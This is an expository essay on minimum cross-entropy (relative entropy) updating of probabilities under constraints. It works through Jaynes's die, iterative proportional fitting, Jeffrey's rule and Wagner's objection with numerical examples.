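# Minimum cross-entropy updating: how the rule works and what it assumes

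## Revising probabilities when the news is a constraint

Minimum cross-entropy updating is a rule for changing probabilities when new information arrives. It covers cases that the ordinary textbook method cannot handle, where the news is a condition that the new probabilities have to meet, such as "the average roll of this die is 4.5", and many sets of probabilities would meet it. The rule selects the set that departs least from the old one, by a particular measure. Philosophers, statisticians and physicists have argued over the rule since at least the early 1970s. Some of its defenders hold that no other way of handling such news is rational. Critics reply that in some very simple cases it shifts opinion on matters that seem unrelated to the news.

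### Degrees of belief and conditioning

The theory represents an agent's opinions as a probability distribution over a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Each possibility's probability is the agent's degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. An event is any subset of the list, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

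Suppose a buyer orders a piece of cloth unseen, with prior probabilities of 0.5 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.2 that it is violet. The shop then says the cloth is not violet. The standard response is conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into zeroing and rescaling. The buyer sets the probability of violet to 0, then multiplies the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Their prior probabilities sum to 0.8, so the factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the posterior is 0.625 for green and 0.375 for blue.

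Green was 5/3 times as likely as blue before the news and still is. The usual reason for keeping that ratio is that "not violet" is true of green cloth and of blue cloth alike, and so favours neither. (This takes for granted that the shop was as likely to volunteer the remark about one as about the other, which is not always a safe thing to assume about informants.)

### News that is not an event

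An agent can condition only on an event from their list, and some news does not correspond to any event on it. Van Fraassen and Halpern (2017), in *Updating Probability*, discuss an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone examines a cloth by candlelight and ends up with probability 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue. If the buyer above had this experience, no event on the three-colour list would account for it. Conditioning would either keep the ratio of green to blue at 5 to 3 or rule out one of them, whereas the glance changed the ratio to 3 to 2. The buyer could in principle use a longer list, with an entry for every way a cloth can look by candlelight, and condition on the look it had, but few people have probabilities for all those looks or could even describe them.

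The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a different example. Someone tosses a black die with white spots onto a black table several thousand times, and a camera records every toss on the same piece of film. The film's density depends on the average number of spots, but not on how often each face came up. Suppose the average is 4.5, where a fair die would give about 3.5. "The average is 4.5" is not true of some faces and false of others, so it is not an event defined on the six faces. It would be an event defined on all possible sequences of several thousand tosses, but the agent's opinion was about a single toss.

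News of this sort still limits what the posterior can be, and the general term for such a limit is a constraint. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, treat a constraint simply as a set of distributions, namely those that satisfy it. Most of the argument about the rule concerns three kinds:

- New probabilities for a partition. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover everything, and the constraint gives each of its cells a new probability. The candlelight glance is an example, with green at 0.6, blue at 0.4 and violet at 0. If the agent's full list also separates wool from cotton, the constraint leaves open how the 0.6 divides between green wool and green cotton.
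- A fixed average. Some quantity has a value at each possibility, as the number of spots does at each face of the die, and the posterior must give it a certain average.
- A fixed conditional probability. The probability of B given A, which is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A, must take a certain value. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, imagine a bag of apples and pears and an agent who learns what share of the apples are expensive ones. The constraint leaves open how many of the fruits are apples, and that turns out to be where the trouble lies.

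Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, points out that the other two kinds of constraint can be rewritten as fixed averages. A probability of 0.6 for green is an average of 0.6 for a quantity equal to 1 if the cloth is green and 0 otherwise. For "given A, the chance of B is 3/4", the quantity is 1 where A and B both hold, 0 where A holds without B, and 3/4 everywhere outside A; its average is 3/4 exactly when the conditional probability is. But this last quantity depends on the number learned, so an agent who had learned 2/3 would be averaging a different quantity, while the spots on a die stay the same whatever their average. Gaifman and Vasudevan therefore treat conditional probabilities and averages of a fixed quantity as separate families when they consider everything an agent might have learned.

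An agent may accept a constraint for different reasons. Gaifman and Vasudevan mention known proportions in an urn, deference to an expert, and, in the candlelight case, nothing beyond the agent's own reaction. Whatever the reason, the agent always learns more than the constraint, if only that a certain message arrived. At some point the agent has to treat this extra information as irrelevant, or there would be no end to what it must consider. Much of the dispute over minimum cross-entropy updating is about when an agent may do so.

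### Relative entropy and the rule

To choose among the distributions that satisfy a constraint, the rule needs a measure of how far each has moved from the prior. Write P for the prior and Q for a candidate posterior. The relative entropy of Q to P is

D(Q,P) = the sum over x of Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ),

where x runs through the list of possibilities. Each term compares the new probability of a possibility with the old one, on a logarithmic scale, and the new probabilities supply the weights. A possibility with Q(x) = 0 contributes nothing. If Q(x) is positive where P(x) is 0, the sum is infinite, so an agent who keeps D finite never revives a possibility that the prior ruled out.

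Suppose the agent thinks a coin is fair, and a candidate posterior gives heads probability 3/4. With natural logarithms, heads contributes 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.304, to the relative entropy, and tails contributes 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about −0.173. The sum is about 0.131.

Single terms can be negative, as the one for tails is, but the total never is. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. We substitute t = P(x)/Q(x), multiply by Q(x) and add up over the possibilities to which Q gives positive probability. The left side is then −D(Q,P). The right side is the sum of P(x) over those possibilities minus the sum of Q(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Relative entropy is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when P and Q agree everywhere, so that the update changes nothing.

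The cross-entropy D(Q,P) of a posterior Q relative to a prior P depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Moving the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4 gives 0.131, while moving it from 3/4 to 1/2 gives 0.144. The difference can be much larger. If the agent sees the coin land heads and moves from 1/2 to 1, D(Q,P) is log 2, about 0.693, but D(P,Q) is infinite. Whenever the agent learned that a possibility with positive prior probability was false, D(P,Q) would be infinite for every admissible posterior, so a rule that minimised it could not even reproduce conditioning.

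Under the minimum cross-entropy rule, the agent adopts the distribution Q that minimizes D(Q,P) among all distributions that satisfy the constraint. If the prior P already satisfies the constraint, the minimum is zero and the agent changes nothing.

In Jaynes's die example, a posterior split evenly between four and five meets the constraint that the average is 4.5, but its relative entropy to the fair die is log 3, about 1.10. The minimum cross-entropy update has a relative entropy of about 0.18. The constraint does not rule out any face, and neither does the update, which assigns probabilities rising from about 0.05 for one spot to about 0.35 for six.

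Van Fraassen explains the rule's appeal by saying that an agent should not jump to unwarranted conclusions or add capricious assumptions. But he adds that the rule meets this standard only if relative entropy is an adequate measure of information, and that the argument for that measure starts from general requirements that not everyone finds modest.

### Names and origins

The rule has several names. Grünwald and Halpern call it minimum relative entropy updating, or MRE. Van Fraassen calls it the "Infomin Principle", short for minimising information, which gave philosophers the word "infomin". *Properties of cross-entropy minimization*, by Shore and Johnson, lists minimum directed divergence and minimum discrimination information as synonyms. The measure being minimised is also called Kullback-Leibler divergence or I-divergence. Gaifman and Vasudevan put the prior first in their notation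 but mean the same sum. Van Fraassen and Halpern describe Jaynes's rule as maximising relative entropy, which is equivalent if relative entropy is defined with a minus sign in front.

"Maximum entropy" is the special case in which the prior gives every possibility the same probability. With n equally likely possibilities, D(Q,P) equals log n minus the entropy of Q, where the entropy of Q is minus the sum of Q(x) log Q(x), so the distribution with the least relative entropy has the most entropy. Gaifman and Vasudevan warn against using this identity to equate the two procedures. Someone who uses maximum entropy to form a first opinion has no earlier opinion to revise, and the uniform distribution is only a tool for the calculation. An objection to using the rule to revise an opinion may not apply unaltered to using it to form one.

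"Cross-entropy" is the most misleading of the names. In "minimum cross-entropy updating" it always means relative entropy, but many writers now use it for a different quantity, minus the sum of Q(x) log P(x), which equals the relative entropy plus the entropy of Q. If Q stays fixed and P varies, as when a statistician fits a model to data, the two quantities differ by a constant, and minimising either gives the same result. Here the prior P stays fixed and Q varies, so minimising them can give different results. For the fair die, cross-entropy in the modern sense is log 6 for every Q, so minimising it would not single out any distribution.

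Kullback and Leibler introduced relative entropy in *On information and sufficiency* (1951), generalising Claude Shannon's definition of information. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they had in mind the statistical problem of discrimination, or telling populations apart. In 1957 Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a way of choosing probabilities when one knows only certain averages, adapting a technique that physicists had used since Maxwell and Boltzmann. Kullback's 1959 book developed the statistical uses of relative entropy. In 1980 P. M. Williams argued that minimising it was the correct general principle for changing degrees of belief, and Shore and Johnson derived the rule from axioms. Van Fraassen also wrote sympathetically about the rule that year, but he reconsidered in a 1981 paper containing the counterexample that most later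 critics have taken up.

### The averaging requirement

Much of the criticism rests on the fact that, before you learn an answer, the average of your possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals your prior. Before the shop answers, the buyer of the cloth gives probability 0.8 to "not violet", which would raise the probability of green to 0.625, and probability 0.2 to "violet", which would lower it to 0. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, which is the prior.

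This holds for any event G and any answer E, because G must occur either with E or without it:

P(G) = P(G and E) + P(G and not E) = P(G given E) × P(E) + P(G given not E) × P(not E).

The general averaging requirement is that a prior must equal the average of the posteriors the agent might come to hold, weighted by their probabilities. If some possible answer would raise the probability of G, another must lower it. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes an example of a violation from Friedrich Spee, a confessor who in 1631 described how witch-hunters counted a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. People who reason this way can't be weighing evidence, because they could have raised their confidence before looking.

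If an agent updates by conditioning, the laws of probability require the prior to be a weighted average of the possible posteriors. It is less obvious that this should hold for an agent who responds to constraints, since the news is not an event in the agent's list. Van Fraassen and Halpern relate the two cases using the United States Senate of 1994, which had 44 Republicans, two of them women, and 56 Democrats, five of them women. If all seven women leave, a fully informed observer conditions on this, and the probability that a senator is a Republican goes from 44/100 to 42/93. Someone who keeps track of parties but not of sex, and whose opinion continues to match the observer's, makes the same small shift from 0.44 to about 0.45 without conditioning on anything in their own list. Van Fraassen and Halpern prove that changes of opinion can be represented as part of some better-informed agent's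 conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with every weight positive.

The definition of the minimum cross-entropy update does not guarantee that the possible posteriors average back to the prior. D(Q,P) depends only on the prior P and the candidate posterior Q, and the only other input is the constraint that actually arrived. Constraints that might have arrived instead do not enter the calculation. Asking whether the posteriors average back to the prior also requires assuming that the agent has probabilities for such things as the average of a die falling between 4 and 5. Gaifman and Vasudevan, who criticize the rule, concede that this is a substantial assumption that a defender might reject.

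## How the minimum cross-entropy update is computed

For most constraints, no formula gives the update directly, but calculus determines its general form. That leaves one number to find for each constraint, however many possibilities there are.

### One fixed average

Suppose the constraint sets the average of a quantity f, such as the number of spots on a die, to the value m. The posterior Q then has to satisfy two conditions: the sum of Q(x) is 1, and the sum of Q(x) f(x) is m. The standard way to minimise something under such conditions is to attach a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each condition and subtract the conditions from the thing being minimised. With multipliers a and t, this gives

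sum of Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ) − a ( sum of Q(x) − 1 ) − t ( sum of Q(x) f(x) − m ).

At the minimum, a small change in any single Q(x) must leave this expression level, so its derivative with respect to Q(x) is zero:

log( Q(x) / P(x) ) + 1 − a − t f(x) = 0.

Solving for Q(x) gives P(x) exp( t f(x) ) times exp(a − 1). The last factor is the same for every x, and its value follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. So

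Q(x) = P(x) exp( t f(x) ) / Z, where Z is the sum over x of P(x) exp( t f(x) ).

The update multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends only on f, then rescales, so the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities with the same value of f stays the same. If t is zero, nothing changes, and a positive t favours possibilities where f is large.

The last step is to choose t so that the average of f under Q equals m. This average is the derivative of log Z with respect to t, so Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, write the requirement by setting that derivative equal to m. The average increases with t at a rate equal to the variance of f under Q, which is positive unless f is constant. For any m strictly between the smallest and largest values of f that the prior allows, exactly one t works, and a computer can find it by trial and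 error.

For Jaynes's die, f is the number of spots, m is 4.5 and the prior is 1/6 for each face. Writing r for exp(t), the probability of k spots is proportional to r to the power k, and the condition on the average reduces to

3r⁵ + r⁴ − r³ − 3r² − 5r − 7 = 0.

The only positive solution is about 1.449, so t is about 0.371. Each face is therefore about 1.449 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot. The probabilities of one through six spots are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

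Three and four together fall from a third of the probability to 0.280. Tilting the distribution along a straight line would also give an average of 4.5, with probabilities of 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. But the line's relative entropy to the fair die is about 0.196, against 0.178 for the update. Compared with the line, the update gives more probability to one and six and less to the four faces in between. This is because the ratio between successive faces is constant, which makes each inner face's probability the geometric mean of its two neighbours', and that is always less than their ordinary average. For averages above about 4.67, the straight line would give face one a negative probability, which can't happen with the update because it multiplies each starting probability by a positive exponential factor.

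### Zeros, and when there is exactly one answer

Since the update multiplies prior probabilities, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose an agent is certain that a die cannot land six and thinks the other faces equally likely. The agent can still update on an average of 4.5, but only by shifting probability among the remaining five faces, and the probability of five rises to about 0.66. If the agent instead learned that the average was 5.5, every distribution satisfying the constraint would have infinite relative entropy to the prior, and the rule would not yield an update. The agent would have to change the prior, and the rule does not specify how.

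The rule reduces a positive probability to zero only if every distribution that satisfies the constraint and has finite relative entropy also does so. The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* proves this by contradiction. It supposes that the minimizing distribution Q gives zero probability to some possibility, while another of these distributions, R, gives it positive probability. Mixing a little of R into Q would then lower D(Q,P), because the slope of q log q tends to minus infinity as q approaches 0, so Q could not be the minimum.

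The rule has exactly one answer whenever the set of allowed distributions is closed and convex, and at least one of them has finite relative entropy to the prior. A set is convex if it includes every mixture of any two of its members. Relative entropy curves upward everywhere, so the halfway mixture of two different distributions has a relative entropy below the average of theirs. If two allowed distributions tied for the minimum, their halfway mixture would also be allowed and would have a lower relative entropy, so a tie is impossible. A set is closed if it includes its own limits, which ensures that a minimum exists.

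Every constraint introduced so far meets the conditions for a unique update, because each can be written as a fixed average, and mixing two distributions with the same average of f gives a third with that average. If an agent believes a coin is fair and learns that heads has a probability of more than 3/4, there is no minimum, because any allowed value can be improved by moving closer to 3/4, which is itself excluded. If the agent instead learns that either heads or tails has a probability of 3/4, the two candidates tie with a cross-entropy of 0.131. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities*, Jaeger (2013) builds a formal language for stating beliefs for the rule to process, and deliberately leaves out both kinds of statement. Its sentences can set a minimum for a probability, but cannot negate such a claim or join two of them with "or".

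### The update as a projection

A zero derivative does not by itself show that the exponential solution is the minimum. A short calculation does, and it also shows what kind of object the update is. Let R be any distribution that satisfies the constraint. Splitting the logarithm gives

D(R,P) = sum of R(x) log( R(x) / Q(x) ) + sum of R(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ).

The first sum is D(R,Q). In the second, log( Q(x) / P(x) ) equals t f(x) − log Z, and since f has average m under R, the sum is t m − log Z. But f has average m under Q too, so by the same reasoning D(Q,P) is also t m − log Z. Therefore

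D(R,P) = D(R,Q) + D(Q,P).

Since D(R,Q) is positive unless R and Q are the same, every rival is further from the prior than Q is.

For the die, the distribution that splits probability evenly between four and five has a relative entropy of about 0.920 to the update. Adding the update's relative entropy to the fair die, 0.178, gives log 3, which is the even split's relative entropy to the fair die.

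The identity has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with relative entropy in place of squared length. Csiszar (1975) developed this comparison in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. The distributions that satisfy the constraint are like a flat plane, the prior is a point off the plane, and the update is the foot of the perpendicular from the prior. Any other point on the plane forms a right-angled triangle with the prior and the update. If the constraint is an inequality, such as "the average is at least 4.5", the allowed set has an edge, and the identity weakens to D(R,P) ≥ D(R,Q) + D(Q,P), which still makes Q the unique minimum.

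Picturing the update as a projection is useful but misleading if taken too literally. Relative entropy is not symmetric, and Csiszar warns that points on the straight segment between the prior and its projection need not have the same projection, as they would in ordinary space. The distributions that do share it lie on a curve, obtained by multiplying the prior by exp( s f(x) ) for various s and rescaling. An agent who first hears that the die averages 4 and is then corrected to 4.5 moves along this curve in two steps and reaches the same distribution as a single update to 4.5 would give.

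### Two constraints at once

When several averages are fixed, the same derivation gives each quantity its own multiplier, and the update multiplies P(x) by exp( t₁ f₁(x) + t₂ f₂(x) + … ). Suppose two events, A and B, give four equally likely cells: both, A only, B only and neither. The agent then learns that A and B each have probability 0.8. Grünwald and Halpern describe constraints on two overlapping events as the simplest case that Jeffrey conditioning cannot handle, because the events do not form a partition.

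The constraints allow the probability of both events to be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. In the minimum cross-entropy update, the constrained quantities are the indicators of A and B, which equal 1 where the event holds and 0 where it does not. The exponential factor is therefore the product of a number that depends on whether A holds and a number that depends on whether B holds. With a uniform prior, this makes the two events independent, so both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, each holds alone with probability 0.16, and neither holds with probability 0.04.

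The events stay independent after the update because they were independent in the prior and the rule preserves this, even though nobody told the agent they were independent. More generally, the rule preserves the odds ratio, which is the probability of both events times the probability of neither, divided by the product of the probabilities of A alone and B alone. The update's factors for A and B each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. If the events are positively associated in the prior, they are also positively associated in the posterior.

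For such priors the answer is harder to find directly, because the two multipliers affect each other. Suppose the prior gives 0.4 to both, 0.1 to A only, 0.1 to B only and 0.4 to neither, so the odds ratio is 16. A simple procedure handles one constraint at a time. It multiplies the two cells inside A by whatever brings their total to 0.8, and the two outside by whatever brings theirs to 0.2. It then does the same for B, then A again, and so on.

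| Step | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rescale for A | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Rescale for B | 0.753 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Rescale for A | 0.706 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| Rescale for B | 0.734 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.815 | 0.800 |
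| Limit | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Each rescaling disturbs the total that the previous one corrected, but by less each time. With the uniform prior, one pass is enough because rescaling for B doesn't change the probability of A.

This method is called iterative proportional fitting. Csiszar traces it to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan on adjusting a table of sample counts when the true row and column totals are known. Ireland and Kullback noticed in 1968 that each rescaling is itself a projection onto one of the constraints. Csiszar pointed out a gap in their proof that the process converges, and supplied a proof that works for any finite list of possibilities, even when the prior gives some of them zero probability.

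The convergence proof uses the Pythagorean identity. Let R be any distribution that satisfies all the constraints and has finite relative entropy to the prior. Each step reduces the relative entropy of R to the current distribution by exactly the relative entropy of the new distribution to the previous one. These reductions have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero. Because the procedure keeps returning to every constraint while its steps shrink, it can only converge to a distribution that satisfies them all, and applying the identity again shows that this distribution is the projection of the original prior. The proof needs at least one such R to exist. If the prior had given zero to "both", none would exist, since two events that each have probability 0.8 must overlap with probability at least 0.6, and the rescaling would never converge.

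When a constraint fixes the average of a quantity more complicated than an indicator, projecting onto it is no longer a simple rescaling. *Information Theory and Statistics* describes a variant, generalised iterative scaling, which corrects for all the constraints in every step and still converges to the update. In *Probability Estimation with Maximum Entropy Principle*, Li and Deutsch (2010) use iterative scaling to estimate the joint probabilities of several discrete variables. They find the direct Lagrange approach difficult for this problem.

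### Keeping or replacing earlier constraints

The table can also describe an agent who learns the two constraints on different days. On Monday the agent learns that A has probability 0.8 and moves to the second row. On Tuesday the agent learns that B has probability 0.8 and applies the rule to this new constraint alone. The probability of A rises to 0.853, so Monday's constraint no longer holds. If the agent had learned the constraints in the opposite order, the probability of B would have moved away from 0.8 instead. If the agent imposes both constraints on Tuesday, the result is the bottom row, where both hold.

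Giffin and Caticha argue that the right procedure depends on the agent's state of information. An agent should update in sequence if the new constraint supersedes the old one, and impose both together if the old constraint is still considered valid. The calculation does not determine which case applies. The rule admits every distribution that satisfies the constraints entered and excludes the rest, so an agent who enters only the new constraint allows the updated distribution to violate the old one.

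Their examples involve a factory that makes loaded dice, each loaded differently. On average, face two is twice as likely to come up as face five. A customer buys one die and tosses it many times. The factory average guides the customer's initial estimate, but the tosses are evidence about this particular die and should be able to override it. A quality control engineer tosses dice drawn at random from the whole output to learn about the factory. The factory average describes what the engineer is studying, so it should still hold after the tosses.

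A smaller example with coins shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, with chances of heads of 0.75 and 0.25, and a customer with one of its coins initially thinks the two kinds equally likely. Learning that the factory's coins have an average chance of heads of 0.6 raises the probability of the first kind to 0.7. The customer then tosses the coin and gets tails. Updating in sequence, which here is ordinary conditioning, lowers the 0.7 to about 0.44, and the expected chance of heads falls to about 0.47. If the customer insisted that the average must still be 0.6, the probability of the first kind would have to return to 0.7 and no number of tosses could change it, which would be absurd for someone asking about a single coin.

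An agent who wants to accumulate constraints does not need to remember the original prior. Imposing both constraints on Monday's distribution gives the same bottom row as imposing them on the prior. This is an instance of a general theorem in Csiszar about projecting onto a larger set and then onto a smaller one inside it. The agent does need a list of the constraints still in force, because they can't be recovered from the distribution. Monday's distribution gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.68, but it doesn't show that the first figure came from the news and the second is only a consequence of the prior and the rule.

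The exception is conditioning on an event, which sets the probability of every outcome outside the event to zero. No later update can make those probabilities positive, so the constraint continues to hold. The customer who sees tails first and then learns about the factory, applying the rule each time, therefore gets 0.7, the same answer as if both constraints had been imposed together.

Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, discusses an alternative in which constraints accumulate automatically. The agent's opinion is a set of distributions, and each new constraint removes the members that violate it, so accepted constraints continue to hold and their order doesn't matter. But if the agent has learned only that A and B each have probability 0.8, the probability of both can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, whereas the minimum cross-entropy rule with a uniform prior gives 0.64.

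## Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule as special cases

When the constraint sets new probabilities for the cells of a partition, a simple formula gives the minimum cross-entropy update without solving for Lagrange multipliers. Jeffrey had already proposed the same formula on other grounds in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Philosophers disagree about whether this match supports minimum cross-entropy updating.

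### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose a partition has cells E₁, E₂ and so on, and an experience leads the agent to give them the new probabilities Q(E₁), Q(E₂) and so on. Jeffrey's rule then sets the new probability of any event A to

Q(A) = Q(E₁) P(A given E₁) + Q(E₂) P(A given E₂) + …

In Jeffrey's own version of the candlelight example, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.30 for green, 0.30 for blue and 0.40 for violet. The look by candlelight changes these to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The agent thinks the cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling the next day if it is green or blue, and a 0.8 chance if it is violet. Before the look, the probability of a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The agent has learned nothing about the market for cloth, but a sale is now less likely because the cloth is probably not violet, the color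 that sells best.

The calculation uses the old chances of sale for each colour, so it assumes that the look did not change them. This assumption, that the probabilities conditional on each cell stay the same, is called rigidity. Jeffrey explains the word in *Decision* by comparison with kinematics, in which engineers study mechanisms as if their rods never bent.

Jeffrey also gives a version of the rule that uses the ratios of new to old probabilities. The look multiplied the probability of green by 7/3, of blue by 5/6 and of violet by 1/8. Given a sale, the old probabilities of the three colours were 3/14, 3/14 and 8/14. Averaging the three factors with these weights gives 0.75, and 0.56 × 0.75 is 0.42 again. So someone who knows the factors and the weights can say that a sale has become a quarter less likely without having a definite probability for it.

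If one cell E gets probability 1, the formula reduces to Q(A) = P(A given E), which is ordinary conditioning. An agent who became certain that the cloth was violet would put the probability of a sale at 0.8.

### Why the rule agrees

Jeffrey's update minimises relative entropy because relative entropy splits into a part between the cells and a part within them. If x belongs to cell E, then Q(x) is Q(E) times Q(x given E), and P(x) splits in the same way. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum of two logarithms, and adding up over all the possibilities gives

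D(Q,P) = sum over cells of Q(E) log( Q(E) / P(E) ) + sum over cells of Q(E) × D(Q given E, P given E).

The constraint fixes every Q(E), so the between-cell part is the same for every distribution that satisfies it. The within-cell part is an average of relative entropies, which are never negative. It is zero exactly when Q and P have the same conditional probabilities within every cell to which Q gives positive probability. This condition is rigidity, so the minimum cross-entropy update is Jeffrey's update.

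For the cloth, the between-cell part is 0.70 log(0.70/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.40), or about 0.444. If the agent keeps the old chances of sale, the within-cell part is zero and 0.444 is the whole relative entropy. If the agent also raised the chance of sale for green cloth from 0.4 to 0.5, the within-cell part would be about 0.014 and the total about 0.458.

The same proof covers conditioning. When E gets probability 1, the between-cell part is fixed at log(1/P(E)), and the within-cell part is zero only if Q is the old distribution conditional on E.

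### What the agreement shows

Williams thought that agreement with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule supported the minimum cross-entropy rule. Conditioning applies when we learn that an event is true, and Jeffrey's rule applies when we learn new probabilities for a partition. If a single principle yields both rules and also gives an answer when we learn an average, it is natural to suppose that the principle justifies them.

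Recovering conditioning and Jeffrey's rule is a reasonable test of a general updating rule, but minimum cross-entropy is not the only rule that passes it. An agent could instead choose the posterior Q that maximizes the sum over x of the square root of P(x)Q(x), which is 1 when the two distributions are the same and smaller otherwise. (Statisticians use this sum to define the Hellinger distance.) Each cell E contributes the square root of P(E)Q(E) times a similar sum over the probabilities conditional on E, and that inner sum reaches its maximum of 1 only under rigidity. The agent would therefore follow Jeffrey's rule, and would condition when an event became certain. But the two rules disagree about averages. For Jaynes's die with an average of 4.5, this rule gives six spots a probability of about 0.37, while minimum cross-entropy gives about 0.35.

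In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell called the use of such rules without a check on rigidity "mechanical updating". They held that an agent has to judge in each case whether the conditional probabilities have stayed the same. Jeffrey agreed, and in *Decision* he treats rigidity as holding only within rough bounds. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he makes the same demand of ordinary conditioning, which is right only if the agent now fully believes the proposition and its relevance to everything else is unchanged.

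Rigidity can easily fail. Suppose the agent who looks at the cloth by candlelight also thinks it looks stained. The new probabilities for the colours might still be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but the chance of a sale given each colour would fall, so 0.42 would be too high for the probability of a sale. Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, works through a less obvious case from Dietrich, List and Bradley. Ann is deciding whether to hire Bob. She thinks he is as likely to be competent as not, and that he has relevant experience with probability 0.8 if he is competent and 0.2 if he isn't. Bob's letter is in poor English, and Ann lowers the probability that he is competent to 1/8. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability that he has experience falls from 0.5 to 0.275. That is reasonable if the poor English bears on Bob's experience only through his competence. But if Ann takes it as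 a sign that he has spent his career abroad, she might well doubt his competence without doubting his experience.

The agent also has to judge which conditional probabilities stay fixed, because they can't all. The look by candlelight leaves the probability of a sale given violet at 0.8, but lowers the probability of violet given a sale from 0.57 to under 0.10. If the partition is fine enough, rigidity doesn't restrict anything. Voorbraak points out that Jeffrey conditioning can turn the uniform distribution into any other, since the agent can make each single possibility a cell. The rule restricts the update only when the agent chooses a coarser partition and judges that the news bears on everything else only through it.

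A defender of the minimum cross-entropy rule can reply that someone who notices a stain has learned more than new probabilities for colours, and should add what else they learned as a further constraint. I think that is correct, but the agent still has to decide when the list of constraints is complete. When the constraints are new probabilities for the cells of a partition, deciding that the list is complete amounts to deciding that rigidity holds.

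### Wagner's objection

The mathematician Carl Wagner goes further and calls the agreement "simply a fluke". *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Wagner 1992) summarises an argument he worked out around 1990, which rests on cases where the news concerns overlapping events.

Suppose the buyer of the cloth, with the same starting probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, telephones the shop instead of looking. The line is bad, and the buyer gives probability 0.8 to the assistant having said "it isn't violet" and 0.2 to "it isn't green". The first remark leaves green and blue, and the second leaves blue and violet. Both include blue, so they do not partition the colours.

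Wagner's generalisation of Jeffrey's rule conditions on each remark separately and averages the results. "It isn't violet" would leave green and blue at 1/2 each, and "it isn't green" would leave blue at 3/7 and violet at 4/7. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 0.400 for green, 0.486 for blue and 0.114 for violet. Wagner justifies this with a condition that plays the same role as rigidity, namely that each remark only rules out whatever is incompatible with it, and the remaining possibilities keep their old relative probabilities.

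Wagner then applies the minimum cross-entropy rule to what the news implies about the colours alone. "Green or blue" must have a probability of at least 0.8, and "blue or violet" at least 0.2. The closest distribution to the prior within these limits is 0.4 for green, 0.4 for blue and 0.2 for violet. Its relative entropy to the prior is about 0.092, compared with about 0.206 for Wagner's answer. Wagner's answer also satisfies the limits, but the rule selects the closer distribution, which does not reflect the extra support for blue, the only colour compatible with both remarks.

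| | Green | Blue | Violet | Relative entropy to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Wagner's rule | 0.400 | 0.486 | 0.114 | 0.206 |
| Minimum cross-entropy, colours only | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.092 |

Wagner's rule uses a judgement that the limits leave out, so the comparison is not quite even. If the buyer also entered that judgement as a constraint, only Wagner's distribution would satisfy all the constraints, and the two methods would agree. But when the cells don't overlap, the minimum cross-entropy rule yields rigidity without the agent having to enter it, whereas here it doesn't yield the corresponding condition. So Wagner has at least shown that the minimum cross-entropy rule can't be relied on to supply such judgements.

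The philosopher Stefan Lukits replied in *Maximum Entropy and Probability Kinematics Constrained by Conditionals* (2015). He argues that in Wagner's special case the principle generalises Jeffrey's rule rather than contradicting it, once the problem includes the relations between what the agent hears and what is true.

The two can be reconciled by using a longer list of possibilities. Suppose the buyer lists all six pairs of a remark and a colour, and starts by treating remark and colour as independent. The buyer then learns that the remarks have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that the two pairs in which the remark is false have probability 0. Splitting the relative entropy by remark, as above, shows that it is smallest when the colours are conditioned on each remark being true, which is exactly Wagner's answer.

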